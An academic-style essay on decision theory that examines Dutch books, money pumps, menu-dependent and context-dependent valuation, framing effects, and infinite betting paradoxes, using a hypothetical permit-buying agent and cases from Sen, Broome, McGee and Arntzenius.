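The agent chooses the second option, although the first pays more whichever boat wins. A Dutch book is bad because the agent would certainly have done better by refusing the bets. Pettigrew therefore thinks that an agent who avoids Dutch books but makes choices like this has little to be pleased about.

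The mistake arises because the credences used to evaluate the first option add up to 0.7 and those used for the second add up to 0.8. A defender of Hedden could require the agent to evaluate both options by its credences in the three separate results. The agent would then choose the first option, as long as at least one of those credences is above 0. But it would avoid the bad choice by ignoring its credence that "X or Y" will win, which is one of the beliefs that cause the inconsistency.

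Pettigrew proves that agents who follow Hedden's rule are safe from such choices only if their credences are probabilities all multiplied by the same number, which is above 0 and at most 1. To exclude numbers below 1, he has to bring back Ramsey's rule for a special case. Dima and Esther, for example, both have a credence of 0 that it will stay dry, but Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. By Hedden's rule, both should pay up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain. Pettigrew thinks Dima is surely allowed to refuse to pay £99, because she considers rain so unlikely. If Ramsey's rule applies in cases like this, he can also make a Dutch book against agents whose number is below 1.

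Hedden's objection therefore weakens the link between inconsistent credences and Dutch books, but it does not make the credences any more reasonable. It also does not help the permit agent, who knows exactly what the permit provides and so has no credences to rescale. The agent maximises expected utility by buying at 69 under the first list and selling at 51 under the second.

### A gap between buying and selling

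Suppose the permit agent will buy the permit only for less than 50 dollars and sell it only for more than 70, whichever list it sees. A trader who sells the agent the permit and buys it back therefore loses more than 20 dollars each time. The agent loses no money and only forgoes some trades, such as buying the permit for 60 dollars under the first list, where it values the permit at 70.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes a one-sided version of this protection. Every Dutch book against Joachim requires him to buy a bet that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, and to sell one that she is an astrophysicist. If his credence that she is an astrophysicist leads him to buy bets but never sell them, nobody can exploit him, yet we would still say he has the same inconsistent credences.

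Weatherson takes the idea to its extreme with an agent that prefers one option to another only if the first is certain to turn out better. Nobody can be sure of making a Dutch book against this agent, however strange its beliefs are, but it is too indecisive to be a model of rationality. Weatherson is more sympathetic to agents with moderately imprecise credences. Such an agent can be represented by a set of probability functions, and it prefers one bet to another only if the first is better according to every function in the set. The permit agent with a gap uses its two valuations in the same way, trading only if the trade is favourable on both.

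This protects an agent only if it keeps what it has whenever its valuations conflict. Weatherson imagines someone whose credence in a claim ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. One bet wins her 45 dollars if the claim is true and loses her 55 if it is false. A second bet wins her 45 dollars if the claim is false and loses her 55 if it is true. The expected value of each bet ranges from −15 to 5 dollars, so she may rationally accept or decline either one. If she accepts both, she is certain to lose 10 dollars. Weatherson's solution is that two actions can each be permissible even when doing both is not.

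Gustafsson is unlikely to find this enough when choices are made in sequence. He discusses agents who follow a plan unless they prefer to leave it, but he sees nothing irrational in leaving a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow. So an agent with no preference between the permit and any sum from 50 to 70 dollars could buy it for 69 one day and sell it for 51 the next without choosing irrationally on either day. He uses money pumps based on such gaps in preference to argue that a rational agent doesn't have them.

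The gap also leaves the agent's preferences unclear. If the agent really prefers the permit to 60 dollars under the first list, then declining to buy it at that price is another choice against its present preference, and costs it more than refusing 51 dollars for a permit it values at 50. If it has no preference between the permit and sums within the gap, it loses nothing by its own standards when it forgoes those trades, but it no longer has two conflicting valuations.

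Even an agent without a gap loses money only in certain conditions. Valuing the permit more whenever it owns one would protect the agent. An agent with the opposite tendency, which values the permit at 70 dollars when it doesn't own one and 50 when it does, will repeatedly buy for 69 and sell for 51, even if nobody shows it a list.

The agent's loss also depends on who controls the context and the prices. A trader who can choose the list and has no competitors takes nearly 20 dollars a round. If many traders compete and everyone can buy and sell permits at 60, the agent will still buy under the first list and sell under the second, but each round will cost it only the fees.

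Gustafsson considers all this a matter of luck that has no bearing on whether the agent's preferences are rational. Weatherson raises the opposite question about the dispositions behind a Dutch book, asking why it isn't enough to be rational in the circumstances we actually face.

### Bad results in one problem, good results in others

In *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018), Pettigrew says it is clearly irrational to make a series of choices when another series is certain to turn out better. He finds it less clear that a state of mind is irrational just because it would lead to such choices in one particular decision problem. The same state might lead to very profitable choices in other problems, and the agent might be unlikely ever to meet the one in which it does badly. Consistent credences never lead to a Dutch book, but they could have other disadvantages. Pettigrew argues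 that to show a state of mind is irrational, we need an alternative that is sure to serve the agent better over the decisions the agent will face.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives an extreme example of how unlikely exploitation can be. Someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is true. Her credences add up to less than 1, so a bettor could exploit her by betting with her on every claim. If she has an independent 99% chance of acting on each credence by accepting the bet, the chance that she accepts all 1,000 bets is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

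In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Jason Konek makes a related criticism of the philosopher Julia Staffel. Staffel showed that one can always move inconsistent credences closer to consistency in a way that makes them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek agrees that susceptibility to a Dutch book is a sign that something is wrong, but thinks the practical value of credences lies in guiding people to actions that produce as much utility as possible.

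Pettigrew's replacement for the Dutch-book argument measures this value directly. He considers all the decision problems an agent might face about a claim, weights each by its probability, and takes the average result of the choices that a given credence would lead to. Suppose the agent receives offers of a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at prices equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buys whenever the price is below its credence p. Its average gain per offer is p − p²/2 if it rains and −p²/2 if it does not. Suppose it also receives offers of a bet on no rain in the same way. We can then compare credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in no rain with credences of 0.35 and 0.65, which add up to 1:

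| Credences in rain and no rain | Average gain if it rains | Average gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.0750 | 0.3750 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.0775 | 0.3775 |

The second pair does better by 0.0025 whatever the weather. Pettigrew uses a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues to show that every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability has a consistent alternative that does better whatever happens. He assumes that the agent has some chance of facing problems in which a change of credence would change its choice. He also measures the value of a set of credences by adding up the values of the individual credences. This way of measuring value resembles the package principle, and Pettigrew thought that he could eventually do without it.

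This is a better argument than the original because it compares the agent's credences with an alternative over a range of decisions. But the advantage may be tiny, as it is here, and Pettigrew leaves open whether a similar argument would work for preferences or utilities.

The permit example shows why that is difficult. Suppose the agent is offered the permit at prices equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, with half the offers made under each list. It buys below 70 under the first list and below 50 under the second. If the permit is worth v dollars to it, an agent that buys below a price p gains an average of (vp − p²/2)/100 dollars per offer. The agent with two prices therefore gains an average of (60v − 1,850)/100. An agent with a single price of 60 gains (60v − 1,800)/100, which is 50 cents more whatever v is.

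But this calculation assumes that the permit is worth the same to the agent under both lists. If it is worth 70 dollars under the first list and 50 under the second, the agent with two prices gains an average of 18.50 dollars per offer and the agent with one price gains 18, which reverses the 50-cent advantage. So we cannot use averages over decision problems to show that the agent's valuations are irrational until we know whether the list can change what the permit is worth to the agent.

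## The view that value may properly depend on context

To say whether a price list changes what the permit is worth, we must first decide what counts as the same permit. Many choices that look inconsistent no longer do once we describe their outcomes more fully. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

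### The last apple

In Sen's best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a dinner guest would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there were two apples, she would take one. Economists usually require that someone who picks an option from a larger set also picks it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest breaks this rule, but nothing seems wrong with her choices. They are *menu-dependent*, which means that her choice between two options depends on what else is available.

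Politeness can also produce a cycle like the professor's. In a version from *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018), a friend offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you take the small apple over the big one so that your friend can have the big one. The cycle disappears if the outcomes include what your friend gets. Having the big apple while your friend gets an orange is then a different outcome from having the big apple while your friend gets a small one, and you can consistently prefer the first.

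Bossert and Suzumura explain why a guest refuses the last apple without treating it as a separate outcome. In their model, a norm is a list of options that the agent must not choose from particular sets, and the agent picks the best of the rest, using the same ranking every time. The guest always ranks an apple above nothing, but the norm forbids her to take the last one. Because the norm rules that apple out before she compares her options, she will refuse it however good it is, whereas a sufficiently good apple should tempt her if taking the last one is only a worse outcome than taking one of several.

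Menus can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain that he prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with it. He would learn from the offer of cocaine which kind of house it is. Like the agent who read the report on fish stocks, he would be responding to new information, and the value of each outcome would stay the same.

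The permit agent can't use any of these explanations. It already knows exactly what the permit provides, so it learns nothing about the bay from a list of expensive permits, and it has no rules of politeness to follow. But it might say that the permit on the first list and the permit on the second are different outcomes.

### When every context makes a new outcome

John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, whose case Filipović (2024) discusses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home instead. Choosing Rome over mountaineering seems to him cultured and not cowardly. We can remove the cycle by counting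 staying at home as two outcomes, one in which he has been a coward and one in which he has not. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

Filipović's example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return on his shares, shows how easily this method can be overused. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as orderly as Maurice's.

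The same trick works for any cycle. The professor can say that contract A is a different thing when the alternative is B than when it is C. No pattern of preferences would then violate transitivity, so the requirement would have no content. Broome calls this the problem of emptiness. The model of norms has a similar problem, because it permits any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one option. A norm that forbids every option the agent does not choose would make any behaviour rational. Bossert and Suzumura do not recommend arbitrary norms, but their definition does not exclude them.

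Money-pump arguments would lose their content too. The foresighted owner in the earlier example paid 18 dollars to avoid seeing the second list. If the list is part of the outcome, refusing every offer would have left the owner with a second-list permit worth 50 dollars. By paying, the owner kept a first-list permit worth 70, or 52 after the fee. It could not have had that permit for free, so Gustafsson's principle does not apply. The agent that bought for 69 and sold for 51 still lost 18 dollars, but only because the permit was worth less to it when it sold, as ice is worth less on a cold day than on a hot one.

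### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome answers that we should count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. Without one, rationality requires the agent to be indifferent. We can apply this condition either by refusing to distinguish the outcomes or by distinguishing them and forbidding a preference between them. Broome regards the two methods as essentially the same.

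In his theory, a justifier has to affect how good an outcome is. If staying at home instead of going mountaineering really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Herb has none, because a Fiat share pays the same return whatever else he might have bought. The permit agent has none either, because the fishing is no better after one list than after the other. Rationality therefore requires the agent to be indifferent between getting the permit after the first list and getting it after the second, so the agent's two prices for it conflict after all. This conclusion doesn't depend on a trader or on any loss.

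The drawback of requiring indifference is that we have to judge single preferences. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. The requirement conflicts with this view, because Herb would be irrational to prefer owning Fiat shares after turning down Renault to owning the same shares after turning down Volkswagen, even if that preference fits with all his others. Broome concludes that a follower of Hume must either allow every pattern of practical preferences or abandon Hume's view.

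Filipović doubts that we can always tell what counts as a justifier. In his version of Maurice's story, Maurice is not worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to go to the mountains himself. Filipović argues that we can say this feeling justifies a preference only if we have already decided whether it makes staying at home worse, which is what the justifier was supposed to settle. And if feeling silly counts, he sees no reason why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons should not.

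This objection shows that Broome's condition cannot replace judgments about what is worth caring about. The condition still has content, though, because those judgments are often easy, as with the permit. The comparison with Herb is also weaker than it looks, because Maurice wants to avoid unpleasant experiences, such as an evening of feeling silly, while Herb's only stated aim is a high return. If Herb also minds how it feels to own certain shares, that description of his aims is wrong, and correcting it makes his case much like Maurice's.

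### Asking what the agent cares about

James Dreier, who wants to keep Hume's view, proposes a test that lets the agent decide what matters. We ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and the alternative, staying at home. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they formed a cycle, or if he had noticed but didn't care about the relation. If he does care, he should be able to rank outcomes that he could never choose between, such as mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". Maurice would prefer the second, because it involves neither fear nor cowardice.

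Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Asked to compare mountaineering with "staying at home when the alternative was Rome", she would choose mountaineering. She fails the test that Maurice passes, although her reasons seem just as good. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer staying at home in that comparison. She passes the test, but this preference has little to do with why her choices form a cycle.

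We seem to be asking the wrong question. For Mauricette, Rome is the outcome that changes with the alternatives, so we should ask her to compare Rome when she could have stayed at home with Rome when she could not. Mamou considers a revised test that would check every preference of this kind, but he thinks it would demand too much of the agent and would not explain which features of the outcomes matter or why.

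His own answer is that decision theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything relevant to the agent. The theory can then require consistent preferences among the outcomes described, but it offers no way to judge the description. This removes much of the worry that the theory is empty, provided that what the agent cares about is a fact independent of its choices. We assumed such a fact in the permit example when we said that the agent cares about fishing and money but not about lists, whereas with real agents we have to find out what they care about.

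Filipović would keep Maurice's three outcomes rather than describe them more finely, and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decisions but not in others. Herb could then be irrational and Maurice rational without any dispute about how many outcomes there are. But we would still need to explain why transitivity is required for investments and not for holidays. The natural explanation is that the rejected alternative can matter to a holiday but not to a return on shares, which is very close to what Broome was trying to establish.

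### One outcome under two descriptions

All these defences rely on some difference between the two outcomes, but in a pure framing effect there is none, and the agent may even know this. Researchers have measured framing effects in people and, more recently, in language models. In the classic experiment, published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of these, 78% chose the gamble.

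Tversky and Kahneman held that any theory of rational choice must include *invariance*, the principle that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. For example, saving 200 of 600 people and letting the other 400 die are the same result. Ramsey similarly objected to choices that depend on the form of the offer.

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the agent knows that both descriptions apply to the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same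 act, so he ranks that act both above and below the same alternative.

Bermúdez thinks this can be a reasonable response to a hard choice. Each description brings out considerations that matter, and a person may be unable to appreciate all of them from any single point of view. Someone who thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience overlooks his daughter, while thinking of it only as murder overlooks the army that depends on him. There may be no neutral description that gives each consideration its proper weight.

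Much of this is right, but it doesn't establish that Agamemnon may rationally have both preferences. He can have a strong reason to sail and a strong reason not to without preferring each option to the other. Since he knows that the sacrifice is both obedience and murder, he can ask how an act that is both compares with losing the expedition. He may find this very hard to answer and may need to look at the act in several ways first. But if he lets his choice depend on whether his priest or his wife described the act last, one of them is deciding for him. Bermúdez's examples therefore give a better reason for considering several frames than for letting the frame determine the preference. They also do little to justify the permit agent's preferences, because a price list doesn't show the agent anything about fishing or money that it would otherwise miss.

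### What stays constant

Comparing values across contexts requires choosing a unit to measure them in, which we have so far taken for granted. In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this with an example about currencies. Here is a simplified version.

In one example, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent will be able to exchange money freely at whichever rate holds. Today the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and one that pays a dollar if the rate is 150. The agent must consider the two rates equally likely if it values a dollar the same at both. Ramsey used this method to identify a credence of 1/2 in heads.

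Now suppose that the tickets pay 150 yen instead. If the rate is 100, the agent can change this into 1.50 dollars, and if the rate is 150, into one dollar. It therefore values the first ticket 1.5 times as much as the second. If 150 yen is worth the same to the agent at both rates, the first rate must be 1.5 times as likely, which gives these results:

| | Dollar has constant value | Yen has constant value |
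|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rate is 100 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Probability that the rate is 150 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Utility of a dollar if the rate is 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Utility of a dollar if the rate is 150 | 1 | 150 |

A ticket that pays x dollars at the first rate and y dollars at the second has an expected utility of x/2 + y/2 under the first column. Under the second, its expected utility is 3/5 × 100x + 2/5 × 150y = 60x + 60y, which is 120 times as much. All such tickets therefore rank in the same order under both columns, and we cannot tell from the agent's choices among them which column contains its real credences. To find out, we would have to know something else about the agent, such as whether it will spend the money in Chicago or in Osaka. Sen's claim that we cannot judge choices by themselves applies here even to an agent whose choices are consistent.

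The permit example has the same ambiguity, because the agent's two prices also fit a constant value for the permit and a changing value for money. But the trader can profit from the permit agent, who sees both lists and so trades at both prices. The trader can't profit from the agent with the tickets, because only one of tomorrow's two possible exchange rates will come about, and nobody can buy yen at one and sell them at the other.

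### Omelettes and impossible acts

In the most influential derivation of expected utility, from 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage assumes that some prizes have constant value. He starts from an agent's preferences among *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to each *state*, which is a way the world might be. To derive utilities, Savage tacitly assumes that for every consequence there is a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state.

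*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) points out that the constant-act assumption fails in Savage's own example, in which a man finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelette if it is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. The assumption requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. An online essay, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, similarly objects that Savage's agent has to rank acts she considers impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by tossing a coin.

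Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts, a better one and a worse one, which they treat as the status quo. Their method has three steps:

1. They find the agent's probabilities from its preferences about which events should bring the better prize. An event is more probable than another if the agent would rather have the prize depend on it.
2. They give each act a utility. If an act ranks between the two constant ones, they look for an event such that the agent is indifferent between the act and getting the better prize if that event happens. The probability of the event is the utility of the act.
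3. They find the value of a consequence x in an event P by considering an act that gives x if P happens and the status quo otherwise. They divide the utility of this act by the probability of P.

Suppose John's credence that the egg is good is 0.8. He is indifferent between a 0.6 chance of the better prize and an act that gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and the status quo otherwise. The omelette then has a utility of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 in the event that the egg is good. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the omelette would be worth if the egg were rotten. The expected utility of any act is the sum of the utilities of its consequences in the events where they occur, each multiplied by the probability of that event.

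The "context" in their title is therefore the event in which a consequence occurs, not the menu or the wording of the offer. For example, an umbrella can have one utility if it rains and another if it doesn't. Their agent still has a single ranking of all acts, whereas the permit agent ranks the permit above 60 dollars under one list and below 60 dollars under the other. So their result does not support context-dependent valuation in the sense that matters for the permit.

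Gaifman and Liu's weaker assumption has two drawbacks. First, their method covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, and some with countably many, but not Savage's acts with a continuous range of consequences, which they think no human decision needs. (Infinite cases have separately led some theorists to make values relative to a decision problem.) Second, they allow Savage's theorem that two acts are equally good if they lead to the same consequences with the same probabilities to fail. For example, if rain has a probability of 1/2, having an umbrella when it rains need not be as good as having one when it stays dry. Gaifman and Liu are not entirely clear on this point, since they state in one passage that a consequence has the same value in every event with a probability above zero, but deny it in a footnote.

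In a later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), Gaifman and Liu argue that the simplified system also gives a more realistic picture of an ideal agent. The system again relies on two constant acts that the agent doesn't consider equally good. Someone still has to choose these acts, and in the currency example, choosing two prizes in dollars rather than two in yen would lead to different probabilities for the same agent.

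### Testing a shift in value

Suppose an agent's price for something changes with the context, and the agent says the outcomes are different. We can check this by asking what it would pay for the difference alone. The owner of the permit paid 18 dollars to avoid the second list, but only because it expected to sell the permit after seeing that list. So we give the agent a permit it cannot sell and ask, before it has seen either list, how much it would pay to see the first list instead of the second. If reading the first list makes owning the permit 20 dollars better, the agent should pay up to 20 dollars. If it would pay nothing, it has put two values on one outcome. If it would pay only 5 dollars, 15 dollars of the difference remain unexplained.

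Maurice passes this test. If he knew he was going to stay at home anyway, he would pay something for the trip he turned down to be Rome rather than the mountains. Mauricette also passes if we ask about Rome, since she would pay to be there without having had the option of staying at home. Herb fails if he cares only about his return. Agamemnon also fails, because he does not have two outcomes to choose between.

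People can be wrong about their reasons, so another useful test is to change the feature the agent mentions while keeping the menu the same. If the host says there are more apples in the kitchen, a guest who was only being polite should take the last one in the basket. If Maurice has a broken leg, nobody could call him a coward for refusing to climb, and he should be happy to stay at home. If their choices stay the same, the stated reasons probably don't explain them.

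Finally, we should ask the agent, under each list, how much the list changes the permit's value. It might say under the first list that the list makes the permit 20 dollars better, and under the second that lists make no difference. Describing the outcomes more finely would then have only moved the inconsistency from how the agent values the permit to how it values the list.

An agent could pass every part of this test and still have strange tastes. For example, it might consistently pay 20 dollars to have read a list of expensive permits, even though nothing else depended on having read it. Broome could say that rationality requires the agent to be indifferent, while a follower of Hume would accept the taste. They would disagree about whether lists are worth caring about, since on either view the agent has assigned different values to two different outcomes.

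## Unbounded utilities, where consistent valuers also face a sure loss

If the permit agent settled on a single price, no trader could profit by buying from it under one list and selling to it under another. Dutch-book arguments depend on a similar guarantee because, as Hájek argued, a sure loss counts against an agent only if a consistent agent could have avoided it. Kemeny and Lehman's theorem provides this guarantee only for finite sets of bets. Vann McGee's "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) describes an infinite set of bets on which an agent with consistent credences and one fixed utility for each outcome is certain to lose money, as long as those utilities have no upper limit.

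### Infinitely many good bets

A utility function is *unbounded* if, for any number, some outcome has a utility greater than that number. Christensen's simple agent has an unbounded utility function because each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, on toss N. The simple agent can choose from an endless list of bets. Bet k wins him 2^k dollars if N is greater than k, costs him 2^k − 1 dollars if N equals k, and is void if N is less than k.

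The chance that N is greater than k is 1/2^k, and so is the chance that N equals k. The expected value of bet k is therefore

(1/2^k) × 2^k − (1/2^k) × (2^k − 1) = 1/2^k,

which is above zero for every k. These are the results of the first four bets:

| Bet | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | void | −3 | +4 | +4 | 1/4 |
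| 3 | void | void | −7 | +8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | void | void | void | −15 | 1/16 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The same loss occurs for larger N. If the first tails comes on toss n, the agent wins the first n − 1 bets and collects 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 2 dollars. He then loses 2^n − 1 dollars on bet n, which leaves him with a net loss of one dollar.

No finite selection of these bets guarantees a loss. If the highest-numbered bet he takes is bet k, the agent wins all his bets whenever N is greater than k. With the first ten bets, for example, he loses one dollar unless the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and wins him 2,046 dollars. Each further bet halves the chance of the big win and roughly doubles its size. When he takes all the bets, he has no chance of the big win and loses one dollar. The expected values of the separate bets add up to 1,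 but the expected value of all of them together is −1.

This simplified book doesn't guarantee a loss in every case, because the agent would win every bet if the coin never landed tails, which has probability zero. McGee's own book covers that case too, as Lopez-Wild explains in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Its first bet loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. Its second loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss. Each bet in McGee's book has an expected value of £1, but together they lose £1 whatever the coin does, even if it lands heads forever.

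### Whether to blame the credences or the utilities

The agent's credences are hard to fault, since he only believes that the coin is fair. If a sure loss on an infinite set of bets showed that credences were defective, this belief would be defective too. Christensen's third premise is that odds are defective for a simple agent if they allow a set of bets that is certain to lose. This premise therefore has to exclude infinite sets like McGee's.

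McGee's book requires prizes whose utilities grow without limit, so it doesn't work against an agent whose utilities all lie below some fixed number. The loss is therefore avoidable, and by Hájek's standard it could still count against unbounded utility functions.

Some philosophers want to use infinite books to defend a law of probability called *countable additivity*. It says that if no two claims on a list can both be true, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each, even if the list is infinite. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) illustrates a violation with the archangel Gabriel. God will pick one of infinitely many planets, and Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. His credence in any particular planet must then be smaller than every positive fraction, yet he is certain that God will pick one.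 Satan offers him a bet on each planet: for planet n, Gabriel pays 2 dollars if God picks it and receives 1/2^n dollars if God does not. Gabriel regards every bet as favourable. But if he accepts them all, he is sure to lose 2 dollars on one and win less than 1 dollar in total on the rest.

Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that such books prove nothing about countable additivity, because McGee's book exploits even agents who respect it. Lopez-Wild thinks this conclusion is hasty and points to a theorem by the statistician David Freedman. If we allow an infinite set of bets only when the running total of gains and losses stays within some fixed limit, then credences that obey all the laws, including countable additivity, are safe from Dutch books, and any others are open to one. Satan's book against Gabriel meets this condition, because Gabriel's total stays between −2 and 1 dollars.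 McGee's book fails it, because the winnings can pass any limit before the loss arrives.

Lopez-Wild then replaces Freedman's condition with the requirement that the expected value of the first n bets approach the expected value of the whole set. This condition does not distinguish the two books. By Gabriel's credences, the expected value of the first n bets approaches 1, although the whole set is certain to lose more than 1. One could calculate the expected values with countably additive credences, but this would assume countable additivity, which the argument is meant to establish. Freedman's condition avoids this problem and is the better basis for the argument.

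None of this helps the permit agent, because the trader needs only two trades to exploit it.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and his colleagues go further than Pettigrew and deny that an infinite Dutch book shows any irrationality in either Gabriel's credences or the simple agent's utilities. They explain why with a puzzle about an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Above all she wants to stay, and her second priority is to eat as much of the apple as possible.

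Satan asks Eve to consider the first piece. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this one too gives her more apple without a penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, so she may as well have it. She is therefore better off taking the first piece whatever else she does, and the same is true of every other piece. If she accepts this reasoning, she takes them all and is expelled from the Garden.

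Suppose first that Eve makes a single decision about the whole apple, choosing which set of pieces to take. Taking every piece is worse than taking none, but taking any finite number is worse than taking one more. No option is best, so she can only take some large finite number. If the apple had finitely many pieces and taking them all carried no penalty, some set would be best, and it would include every piece that was worth taking whatever else she did. This reasoning fails with infinitely many pieces because there may be no best set.

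The same reasoning applies to McGee's book. An agent who can choose any set of bets should take a large finite number of them. He can consistently regard each bet as favourable and the whole set as unfavourable, because the package principle fails for infinite sets. This also undermines versions of the argument that treat the loss only as a sign of inconsistency, since the agent's judgments about the separate bets do not conflict with his judgment about the whole set.

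The case is different if Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself at the start to a plan such as taking only the first million pieces, she should. If she can't, and is sure that no choice she makes will influence her later choices, she does better to take each piece, and ends up expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. None of them can save her by refusing a piece, so each should recommend taking it.

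They conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Her ability to bind herself would have to be very reliable. If she had an independent chance of one in ten million of breaking her resolution at each later piece, she would still take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

This account of the single decision is convincing. To accept the account of the sequence, we would have to accept that someone can knowingly ruin herself through a series of rational choices. We can't use backward induction to work out what Eve should do instead, because there is no last piece to start from, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences could reason backward from the dean's last offer.

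### Swapping one gamble for another

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that unbounded utilities lead to trouble even when there are only two decisions. Their example is Lin, who values money as a simple agent does. She has a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value:

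1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

A version that stopped after n tosses would be worth n dollars to Lin. The full gamble is better than every such version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it is certain to pay only a finite sum, so she would be foolish to trade anything she valued more than every finite sum, such as true love, for the ticket. The ticket therefore has no fair price, because anything she offered for it would be too little or too much.

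Suppose Lin holds ticket A, and ticket B is for the same gamble with a different coin. She is indifferent between them, so she would not pay 100 dollars to exchange A for B. A trader then tells her that A will pay 16 dollars, and offers her that exchange for 100 dollars. She accepts, because she values an unplayed ticket more than any finite sum. Whatever amount she learns A will pay, she will pay for an exchange that she would have refused before learning it.

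If Lin foresees this, she can expect to finish with B and 100 dollars less. She would rather have A and 50 dollars less, so she will pay the trader 50 dollars to go away without telling her the result. But she could have listened to him, declined the exchange and kept both A and the 50 dollars. This works even if Lin is not indifferent between the tickets, because as long as she ranks them, the trader can choose which one to start with.

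The permit owner also paid to keep the trader away, but its valuation changed with the price list. Lin's utility for every sum of money stays the same, and her credences obey the laws of probability. Arntzenius and his colleagues discuss a similar pair of lottery tickets and point out that one can control which ticket such a person prefers by choosing what to tell her. If Lin learned the result of B instead of A, she would want to keep A.

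Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. The principle applies to any finite or countably infinite list of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one event, then B is strictly better overall. Lin prefers ticket B given any result for ticket A, so the principle requires her to prefer B now. But she also prefers A given any result for B, so it requires her to prefer A as well, which is inconsistent with preferring B.

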